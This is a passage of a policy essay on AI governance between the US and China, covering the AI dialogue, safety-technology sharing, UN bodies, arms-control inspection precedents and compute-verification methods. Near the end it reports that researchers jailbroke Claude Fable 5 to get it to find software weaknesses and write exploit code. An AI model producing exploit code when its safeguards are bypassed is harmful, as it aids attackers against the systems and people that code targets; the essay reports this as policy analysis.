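The most closely watched attempt at common AI standards, between the two main rivals, the United States and China, has so far produced very little that could be called a standard. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports a statement by China's commerce ministry that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent set up an AI dialogue in September 2026 and held a first session. Roytburg (2026) also reported that session in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, published the day Trump and Xi met at the White House. The two governments then announced that they would continue the dialogue and open a communication channel for AI incidents.

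ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' September texts together. The texts are nearly identical, but later statements by officials on each side differ more.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| **Task** | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
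| **Next session** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **Relation to global rules** | Must not lead to global governance | A pathway to global governance, with the UN at its centre |
| **Military decisions** | Humans always involved, according to Bessent | AI always under human control, with no mention of military decisions |
| **Joint rules** | "Joint guardrails", according to Trump | "Communication and coordination" |

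The United States and China do not even agree on what to call the technology. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but continued to write "AI". The difference would matter far more in a rule than it does in talks, because "super intelligence" might cover every AI system or only systems more capable than any that exist.

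The incident channel has a larger gap. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. At talks before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Bessent has mentioned runaway AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state groups as subjects for future talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

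The Soviet–American agreement of 1971 on nuclear accidents is a closer model for the channel than the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which commentators have compared it. Under the agreement, each side promised to notify the other at once of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. If an agreement doesn't specify which incidents must be reported, the government that had the accident decides whether it was serious enough to report. It will often prefer not to, because reporting that an AI agent broke into a foreign network also reveals that the agent was able to.

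In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides "expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, The Straits Times reported. This was an expectation about future talks, and he did not say that either country would slow its AI development. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

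The understanding on military AI came out of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as Rediff quotes him, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention that the leaders discussed military decisions.

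Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. An unwritten understanding can be useful if both leaders pass it on to their generals, but each side may remember it differently, and Bessent's own account contains two rules. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a route, while "major military actions" might cover little more than the start of a war. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Requiring humans to be "involved" is also a weak standard, since an officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets would meet it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits say which decisions must stay with humans.

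The two governments have shown that they can put such understandings in writing. The White House account of a November 2024 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi records that both leaders wanted humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen itself, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration on reducing nuclear risks. The new understanding covers more decisions than the 2024 one but is less well documented.

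Trump went further on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change from before the September summit, when he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. At the same briefing, he said he wanted China to get only older chips. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

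This reading is plausible, and such a combination need not be unfair to China. A state can share a safety test with a rival without having to supply it with the best chips. A more practical worry is that He and Bessent lead both the AI dialogue and the trade talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes new American export curbs in the days before Shenzhen and Chinese threats of countermeasures. Either side could suspend the AI talks in protest over chips, much as China broke off nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

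Other countries have a different reason to worry. When OpenAI's agents intruded on an Australian government portal, Australia needed a warning, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have given it one. Talks between the United States and China alone are a sensible way for the two rivals to start, but a poor way to write rules that every other country will have to live with.

### When rivals can share safety technology

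If the dialogue gets as far as exchanging test methods, each government will have to decide how much it can safely teach the other. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this problem in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), using American efforts to share nuclear safety and security technology with other nuclear powers. He argues that the outcome depends heavily on how complex the technology is. Scientists can pass on a simple idea in a speech or an article, but sharing a complex system also requires tacit knowledge, which specialists pick up by working side by side, and the governments must trust each other enough to let them do so.

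By 1962, American engineers had developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. That December, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described the principle in a public speech that he meant Moscow to hear. The United States gave away no designs and asked for nothing in return. Soviet engineers could build their own locks, so they didn't need to trust American equipment.

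Russia in the 1990s needed much more help. After the Soviet collapse, its laboratories had to guard and account for large stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium with little money. American and Russian weapons scientists already knew one another, partly through a joint experiment in 1988 in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. From 1994 their laboratories worked together directly on fences, sensors and accounting systems. The Russians had to show the Americans a good deal about their sites, and personal trust made this easier to accept.

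Cooperation with China never got that far. American officials declined to share their weapon locks in the early 1990s because they feared that China would learn too much about American warheads. Laboratories in the two countries did begin working together to protect nuclear material, and held a demonstration in Beijing in 1998. The following year a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American weapons secrets, and the programme ended. The scientists had had only a few years to build relations, which were too weak to survive a political crisis.

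For AI, this suggests starting with what a government can publish. The general design of a test for deceptive behaviour is similar to the principle of the lock, since a rival can read about it and build its own version. Advice on protecting a model from theft is more like the Russian work, because it is hard to give without learning where the other side's defences are weak. Some AI tests pose a problem that the locks did not, because a detailed set of questions about making a virus can measure a model's ability but can also show a developer what to train the model to do. For these tests, states could exchange the scoring method and keep the questions secret.

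Sharing safety technology could lead a rival to take more risks, but only if fear of accidents had been holding it back. Suppose a rival carries out ten large training runs a year, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious accident. Shared safety methods halve the chance per run, but they also make the rival confident enough to carry out twenty. The expected number of accidents stays at 0.1 a year, and the rival advances twice as fast. A rival that was already going as fast as its chips allowed would become safer without speeding up. On the public evidence of 2026, chips limit Chinese developers more than caution does, which favours sharing.

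Another reason to share knowledge before equipment is that the recipient may distrust the equipment. When the United States considered offering weapon locks to Pakistan after 2001, Pakistani officials reportedly suspected that the devices might contain a hidden switch. A published method does not raise this fear, since the recipient writes its own software.

### Bodies with more members

Several international bodies involve more states in this work. They differ considerably in who may join, but all have almost no power to compel compliance.

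| | Who takes part | How it decides | What it can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network of AI institutes** | Ten founding members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya | By agreement among the institutes | Nothing |
| **UN scientific panel** | Forty experts, serving in their own names for three years | The experts agree on reports | Nothing |
| **UN Global Dialogue** | All UN member states, with companies and researchers | The chairs summarise the discussion | Nothing |
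| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | Open to interested states, on China's proposal | The 2025 proposal left this open | The 2025 proposal left this open |

National AI safety institutes do the most technical part of this work. They launched their network in San Francisco in November 2024, and American, British and Singaporean testers ran trials on the same Meta model to help develop a common testing method. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits the network's role, which is to compare measurements and leave policy to governments. Because China is not a member, the network can align the tests of American allies but cannot establish shared standards between the United States and China.

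The UN bodies are open to every country. The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 and confined both to non-military AI. The panel summarises research every year but may not prescribe policy. No more than two of its members may share a nationality, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. These bodies can help a small state understand the risks, but they cannot get it access to a frontier model or make an AI laboratory answer its questions.

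In July 2025, China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, and presented it as a way to spread the benefits of AI to developing countries. At the following year's conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Those countries would naturally form the core of the organisation's membership. Their gains will depend on its voting rules and budget. If China pays most of the costs and supplies most of the models, equal votes alone will not give the other members much influence.

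Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. This is wrong as a description of the UN bodies, none of which can control anything at present, but it has more force as a warning about what standards can become. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade normally requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. A voluntary text on AI testing could therefore acquire legal weight that its drafters never voted on, although members may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose.

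By contrast, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for AI that benefits all and wanted the UN to have the central role in governance, according to Yeni Şafak. This position carries little risk for China, because the General Assembly gives each state one vote and is unlikely to adopt rules that a large majority of developing countries dislike, and China has many friends among them. The American position is equally convenient for the United States, because its companies are ahead in AI.

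In 2024, a UN advisory body examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none. The excluded states were mostly in the Global South, though some had probably never asked to join. A group of seven can also draft a technical text faster than a group of 190. But the 118 include countries whose languages the safety tests may not cover and whose hospitals may use the tested models. A test that checks for dangerous answers only in English will pass a model that gives them only in Swahili, and the people drafting the standard may not think to test other languages.

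A formal seat is only part of the remedy. International standards bodies usually give each national member a vote, but the drafts come from people whose employers can pay them to attend meetings for years. Many of these employers are large technology companies. Two funded engineers on a drafting committee might give a poorer state more influence than a vote on the finished text.

### What the six tests show

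The US–China dialogue scores well on the six tests, mainly because it does so little. Both sides write its terms, and neither has accepted a duty that the other escapes. Neither can use it to interfere in the other's choices, so there is little to contest, and either can leave with almost no loss. It neither widens nor narrows the gap between them. It does worst on the test of purpose, because the officials who run it also bargain over chips and tariffs.

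"Joint guardrails" would need a separate assessment, based on whom they bound. If they applied only to American and Chinese laboratories, other states would have little reason to object and would probably be safer. If the two governments also imposed them on foreign developers, the arrangement would begin to resemble a condominium, or joint rule by two powers, with the same faults as the two-power ceiling.

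The institutes' network is open about its methods and easy to leave, but its members chose one another, and its tests may become standard before states outside it have seen a draft. The UN bodies share authorship most fairly. Like the dialogue, they meet most of the other criteria because they have no power to abuse, but they also give a government no assurance about what its rival is doing.

Safety standards carry the greatest risk of giving some governments control over others when market access depends on meeting them. A country may have had no part in writing the test, may be unable to run it and may lose its customers if it refuses it. Those who write the test can avoid most of these problems by publishing the method, applying it to their own existing models from the same date and letting an independent laboratory hear appeals against failed results. They can also give adopting states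 a vote when the test is revised, which in AI will be often. If a leading state refuses all of these measures, others will find it hard to believe that the test is only about safety.

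## Inspection that does not become spying or leverage

A government that suspects its rival of withholding models from the agreed tests will want to send inspectors, and the rival will worry about what else they might see.

An inspection that reveals enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement may also reveal enough to help a rival harm that state. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Other scholars often blame the scarcity of arms control on the fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could always remove this fear by letting inspectors in, so scholars need to explain why states keep them out.

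### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

In their model, state B could build a new weapon in secret, and state A offers B concessions for not doing so. Let λ be the chance that B's effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that A detects the effort. The attempt costs B *k*, and the weapon would leave B better off by *G* than punishment would. The most that A can offer B for keeping the deal is *S*, which B loses if A finds out. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, B keeps the deal if

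[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is what B expects to lose by cheating. B loses *S* if the weapon works, because A will certainly notice, and also if the attempt fails but A detects it. The right side is what B expects to gain. Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is 4, *G* is 12 and *k* is 0.2. If the effort has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, A needs to detect cheating about 17 percent of the time. If the chance of success is 20 percent, A needs to detect it about 44 percent of the time. A state that could succeed quickly needs closer watching, but detection doesn't have to be certain in either case.

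The more A learns about B through inspection, the better A would do in a conflict. Past some point, A would gain more by exploiting what it knows than by keeping the deal, so B will not allow inspection to go that far. If the most inspection B can safely allow gives A a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation, a deal is possible with the slower programme but not with the faster one, even though both sides would gain from an agreement in either case.

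Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be hardest when a banned item is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. All of this is true of AI models. Chips are much easier to inspect, because an inspector can count them without learning what they compute.

### The evidence from earlier arms control

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies and reporters could see the work. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspection, and Britain resisted it. Its navy minister feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", which might convince France that British promises of protection were worthless. Inspection can therefore hurt a state that has broken no rules, because it can expose the state's weakness.

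The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how a less intrusive method can make inspection acceptable. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually rejected the idea too, because Soviet inspectors would have seen too much of American industry. In the second round, the Americans proposed close inspection of a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. The Americans knew that this would miss some violations, but it caught enough of them at much less risk.

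Another reason Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspection was that they came to think their generals opposed it mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Officials who object to inspectors on security grounds may be protecting themselves, so a government should test their claims before giving up on an agreement.

This also complicates Coe and Vaynman's evidence, because they judge the severity of the trade-off largely from what officials said at the time. They note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending a safer form of inspection would have prevented. Their cases show convincingly that governments worry about the trade-off. It is less certain that the trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control, since the INF Treaty also owed much to Mikhail Gorbachev's wider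 change of policy.

### Four ways to send inspectors

| | What inspectors could see | Who sent them | What limited them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)** | Declared nuclear material and, in many states, other sites on request | An international agency with its own staff | A narrow purpose, secrecy duties and the state's right to reject individual inspectors |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | Declared plants and, after a challenge, any site | An international organisation in The Hague | Managed access, which lets the host cover what is unrelated to chemical weapons |
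| **Argentine–Brazilian agency (ABACC)** | All nuclear material in both countries | The two neighbours jointly | Each country's inspectors visit the other under the same rules |
| **UN inspections in Iraq, 1991–98** | Almost anything | The Security Council, with experts on loan from governments | Very little, until a 1998 deal on palaces |

IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of checks, work like an audit. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds at each plant, and inspectors compare its books with their own measurements. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras. For decades inspectors looked mainly at declared places, which is how Iraq could hide a weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency's members agreed on an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to undeclared places in the states that accept it, usually with a day's notice.

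The agency has no spies of its own, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. This help is less dangerous if information flows only to the inspectors. A state can reasonably accept a visit prompted by a rival's satellite photograph if the rival doesn't get the inspectors' notes.

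Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. The host cannot refuse, but it can manage access by putting away papers, logging off computers, covering equipment and limiting sample tests to checking for banned chemicals. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has covered is not a violation. A three-quarters majority of the organisation's executive council can block a frivolous or abusive request. These rules are sensible, but members requested no challenge inspections in the convention's first quarter-century, so managed access has not been tested in a case where one state openly accused another.

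By the late 1980s, Argentina and Brazil each had a uranium enrichment plant that no international inspector visited. In 1991 they founded a joint inspection agency, ABACC, to reassure each other, and since then Brazilians have inspected Argentine plants and Argentines have inspected Brazilian ones. If either side pried too much, it could expect the same in return. The two countries might have covered for each other, so outsiders had no particular reason to trust the arrangement, and a further agreement brought in the IAEA. In 2004 Brazil still refused to let IAEA inspectors see its centrifuges in full, and the two sides settled on checks of the equipment around them.

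Through a joint agency, ABACC, Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear facilities as equals, without either gaining control over the other. The United States and China could inspect each other's data centres on similar terms, with a third party present to reassure other countries. But Argentina and Brazil had been improving their relations for years before they set up ABACC, and neither was preparing for a war with the other, so their example is little evidence of whether hostile equals would agree to such inspections.

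In Iraq, weapons inspections were used against the government being inspected. After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and set up a commission, UNSCOM, to make sure it did. The United States was meanwhile trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes was also in charge of Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security.

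Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing visits to the palaces and to this office. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. They had some reason for suspicion, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected. But a government that fears a coup will obstruct inspectors whether or not it has anything else to hide, so the Americans couldn't tell from the obstruction alone whether Iraq was hiding weapons.

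Coe and Vaynman believe that without the trade-off, inspections would have satisfied the United States and prevented the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This seems too strong. A 1998 American law made removing Saddam's government official policy, and a state that wants another government gone may not settle for proof of disarmament. Better inspection methods can't solve this problem, because in that case the inspected state has no reason to believe that compliance will protect it.

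When the UN replaced UNSCOM in 1999, it fixed one fault by making the new inspectors UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments. An AI inspectorate should start with the same rule, because inspectors who return to a rival's ministry or laboratory after two years will take what they have learned with them.

### What an AI inspector would check

Suppose two governments agree that any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute must pass an agreed safety test. Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divide the work of checking such a rule into four questions:

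- Did the declared computations happen as the company reported them?
- Do the resulting models, data and code meet the rule?
- Did the declared data centres carry out any other large computations?
- Are there large data centres that nobody declared?

An inspectorate needs a good answer to all four questions. Knowing everything about the declared data centres would help little if a state could hide another one. The proposals cover only large-scale work, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for months. This exempts small companies and universities, but it also leaves out dangerous uses that need little compute.

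**Counting chips** addresses the last question. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. Inspectors would record where the chips go, count them on site and leave cameras to show that they stay there. This would reveal the location and size of the host's data centres, which would be useful to a military planner. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

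If the chips themselves help with verification, inspectors also have to know that nobody altered them during manufacture. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that inspectors test a random one in every thousand finished devices. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 altered chips. Each has a 0.999 chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all of them stay out is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 percent. The inspectors therefore pick at least one altered chip with a probability of

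1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63 percent

A footnote in the paper gives this formula but mislabels it as the chance of picking none. Inspectors would have to sample about three chips in a thousand to raise the probability to 95 percent, since 1 − 0.997<sup>1000</sup> is about 0.95. These figures assume that the test always recognises an altered chip. If it recognised only half of them, the same sample would have about a 78 percent chance of detecting at least one.

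Sampling at this rate is cheap. Inspectors would take 3,000 chips from a million. Baker and colleagues assume an Nvidia H100 costs $30,000, so even if testing destroyed every sampled chip, the loss would be $90 million out of $30 billion. Sampling new chips also reveals little about a country's AI, because they have no models or data on them. But the manufacturer has to let inspectors study the chip's design, so the design needs protection against theft.

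**Checking declared computations** brings inspectors closer to a company's secrets. The company could save intermediate versions of its model during training, and the inspectorate could repeat random stretches of the run to see whether the results roughly match. The inspectorate would supply the computers for this, so that it could trust the results, while the host would guard the building and control what leaves it, so that the model doesn't leak. Ideally, only a short answer would leave, such as "the declaration is accurate".

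Inspectors can check whether a data centre was used for anything besides its declared work by counting chip-hours. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that declared work used 6.9 million, only 300,000 are left, so a forbidden training run that needs 5 million cannot have taken place there that month. The inspectors don't need to know what filled the remaining hours, but they must accurately estimate how many hours the declared work should have taken.

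*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world. A device would convert all the traffic into timestamped hashes, which are short codes that change completely if the data changes at all. The inspectorate could keep the hashes without keeping the traffic. If it later asked about a certain week, the company would have to show that its declared work matched the hashes from that week. This would give inspectors evidence of what the computers did, but they would still need another method to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

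**Confirming a claim without revealing the model** is the most ambitious goal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that observes its work. Together, these processors could certify that a company trained a model with less than an agreed number of FLOP, without disclosing the exact number or anything else about the model. The hardware would act as a neutral inspector that both sides trusted. The same processors could also enforce rules by blocking certain work, which would hand over far more power than reporting on compliance.

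Some useful checks are simpler. Scher and Thiergart describe connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group can still send text to users, but it cannot efficiently join a large training run, because training requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code. Like the sensor at the Soviet missile plant, this check would settle one question without exposing other information.

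### What is ready and what is still research

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions on its own.

| Layer | How it works | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Research. Current features are probably not secure enough against a state |
| **Network taps** | Separate devices record data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Research. The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
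| **Analog sensors** | Meters record power use and other signals, which analysts compare with declared work | Research. Several technical problems have no full solution |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff can safely report violations to inspectors | Usable soon. Reliability is unclear |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff within an agreed scope | Usable soon. Reliability is unclear |
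| **National intelligence** | Each state watches the other with its own means | In use now. Others cannot easily check the results |

Several layers are more likely to catch a violation than one. If three layers each had a 50 percent chance of catching it, and their failures were independent, at least one would catch it 87.5 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, but that judgement is based on their designs, because nobody has run them side by side. A state that could keep its engineers quiet might weaken whistleblowing and interviews at the same time.

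The layers that depend on people are the most ready because building a frontier model takes so many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people may know about a training run, so these layers could become less useful just as the technical ones improve.

Work from 2026 leaves this division largely unchanged. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to track chips and enforce compute thresholds, but it considers only their technical feasibility. It deliberately leaves out the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections that may decide whether governments adopt them.

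Physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, which is why Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful. But an agreement signed next year would rely mainly on people walking through data centres, questioning staff and spying, which are the methods that reveal most. Technical layers could make verification less intrusive, but most of them need years of work. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for hardware guarantees in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025, a tiny fraction of the cost of a single data centre. A government that dislikes foreign inspectors has a good reason to fund the research before it needs the results.

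### Keeping inspection from becoming leverage

An inspector can do harm without stealing anything. In the hypothetical pact, for example, the two rivals timed their inspections to disrupt each other's product launches. Requiring long notice before each visit would prevent that, but it would also warn anyone who was cheating.

Scheduling inspections by lottery would avoid much of the conflict over their timing. If each large data centre had a 1 in 52 chance of a visit every week, it would average about one visit a year, on dates that the host could not predict and its rival could not choose. Governments would still want some visits to investigate specific suspicions. They would be less able to use these visits for pressure if there were a small yearly quota and a council that could reject abusive requests, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's council can.

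Somebody also has to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary pause or a partial penalty. A rival that controlled every step could use a faulty power meter as a reason to shut down a competitor. IAEA inspectors report what they find and leave punishment to governments, mostly through the Security Council. This separation protects the inspectors' reputation, but the Security Council is a poor model for AI because the United States and China can each veto action against themselves.

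Baker and colleagues say both rivals would find a third party easier to trust, though it would take longer to set up and would lack the great powers' intelligence services. As an intermediate option, they mention a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Middle powers could supply these interviewers, and would learn something about what the frontier states were doing without having to own a frontier model.

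### Would only open societies comply?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that these proposals overlook the main problem, which is unequal compliance. American courts and officials would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. They also argue that China wants an agreement because it is behind and would gain if the United States slowed down. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on arms control.

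Without inspection, an agreement can favour the country that is better able to hide violations. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it. A free press and independent courts would make such a programme much harder to hide in the United States. This difference is a reason to insist on inspection, which gives more new information to the side that cannot already read about the other in the newspapers. Coe and Vaynman found that American governments in the Cold War thought their country's openness put them at a disadvantage, so they wanted inspectors more than Moscow did.

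Dodge and Hochberg reply that verification is almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack without any visible change in an inventory. They say that Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part of their article that contains this claim. The objection is a good one against rules about how people use a model, but it is weaker against a limit on large training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for months. The article does not examine the methods for checking those runs.

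A treaty can also fail because nobody acts on what the inspectors find, and better inspection will not fix that. In their German example, as they say themselves, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty but lacked the will to respond. The British and French believed that inspection in Germany had worked while it lasted.

The United States committed the best-known abuse of inspectors' access, in Iraq, so the record doesn't divide simply into honest open states and dishonest closed ones. A Chinese official who worried that AI inspectors would work for the CIA could cite that case. That official and an American worried about Chinese cheating would both need rules that don't depend on the other side's good character.

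China may have more to lose from inspection than the United States, because it keeps more secret, so it may refuse the access that would make an agreement safe for Americans. The methods that are ready now are also likely to work least well in China, where an engineer who reported a violation to foreigners could face prison. A limit on frontier training that relied on whistleblowers and interviews would therefore give Beijing more assurance of American compliance than it gave Washington of Chinese compliance. Until the technical layers work, the two governments can safely agree only on limits whose violation they could detect through chip counts, site visits and their own intelligence.

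## Chips, models and fuel: supply as a source of power

A government that cannot yet inspect its rivals can still influence how other countries use AI by deciding what to sell them. Most countries buy their advanced chips abroad and rent frontier models from foreign companies. Sellers can attach terms that could make AI safer. For example, a chip maker might supply only data centres that protect their models from theft and let inspectors count the chips.

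A supplier that can cut off access at will has a form of control over its customer, even if it never uses it. The strength of that control depends on what the customer would lose. Suppose a foreign model is worth 10 a year to a government, and the best home-grown model is worth 6. Ministries build their systems around the foreign model, so the government would lose 30 in a sudden cut-off. If *r* is the chance of a cut-off in any year, the foreign model is worth 10 − 30*r*, and renting it is better if *r* is below 4/30, or about 13 percent. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent should therefore rent. But once it depends on the model, the supplier can threaten a cut-off and demand anything worth up to 30, even though the government gained only 4 a year by renting abroad.

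A narrowly worded supply condition can limit this power. In the hypothetical access deal, the supplier could suspend service for "security reasons" that it alone defined, so it could use the clause to put pressure on the buyer even in a dispute over tax. A narrower contract might let the supplier suspend service only if inspectors found the buyer's models poorly guarded and the buyer didn't fix the problem within thirty days.

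### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work on software security. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company could not check its users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips.

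eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reports that the order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and cited national security without giving details. The concern was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the weakness.

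The government had reason to worry. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits such weaknesses better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. If these safeguards failed for one task, officials could reasonably fear that they would fail for a more dangerous one. A hostile state could do great damage while experts were still studying the report. The government had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The White House said Anthropic had been too slow to fix the problem, according to Realtid's *Trumps stopp av Anthropic chockar hela branschen*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the company had refused to fix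 it, according to a Tom's Hardware headline cited in *Fable 5 is back* (2026).

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak revealed little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. In its tests, several weaker models found the same weaknesses, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could write the same exploit code. In a statement quoted by Gold in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, the company said that recalling a product over so narrow a flaw would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and the report that government testers agreed its old and new safeguards were extremely strong also comes from Anthropic.

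The form of the order is harder to defend than the motive. A jailbreak works just as well for a criminal in Ohio as for one abroad, and a British hospital using Fable 5 was no danger to the United States. Suspending the model for everyone until Anthropic fixed the flaw would have matched the stated danger better. Even if officials were mainly worried about foreign spies, they had little reason to treat close allies like adversaries.

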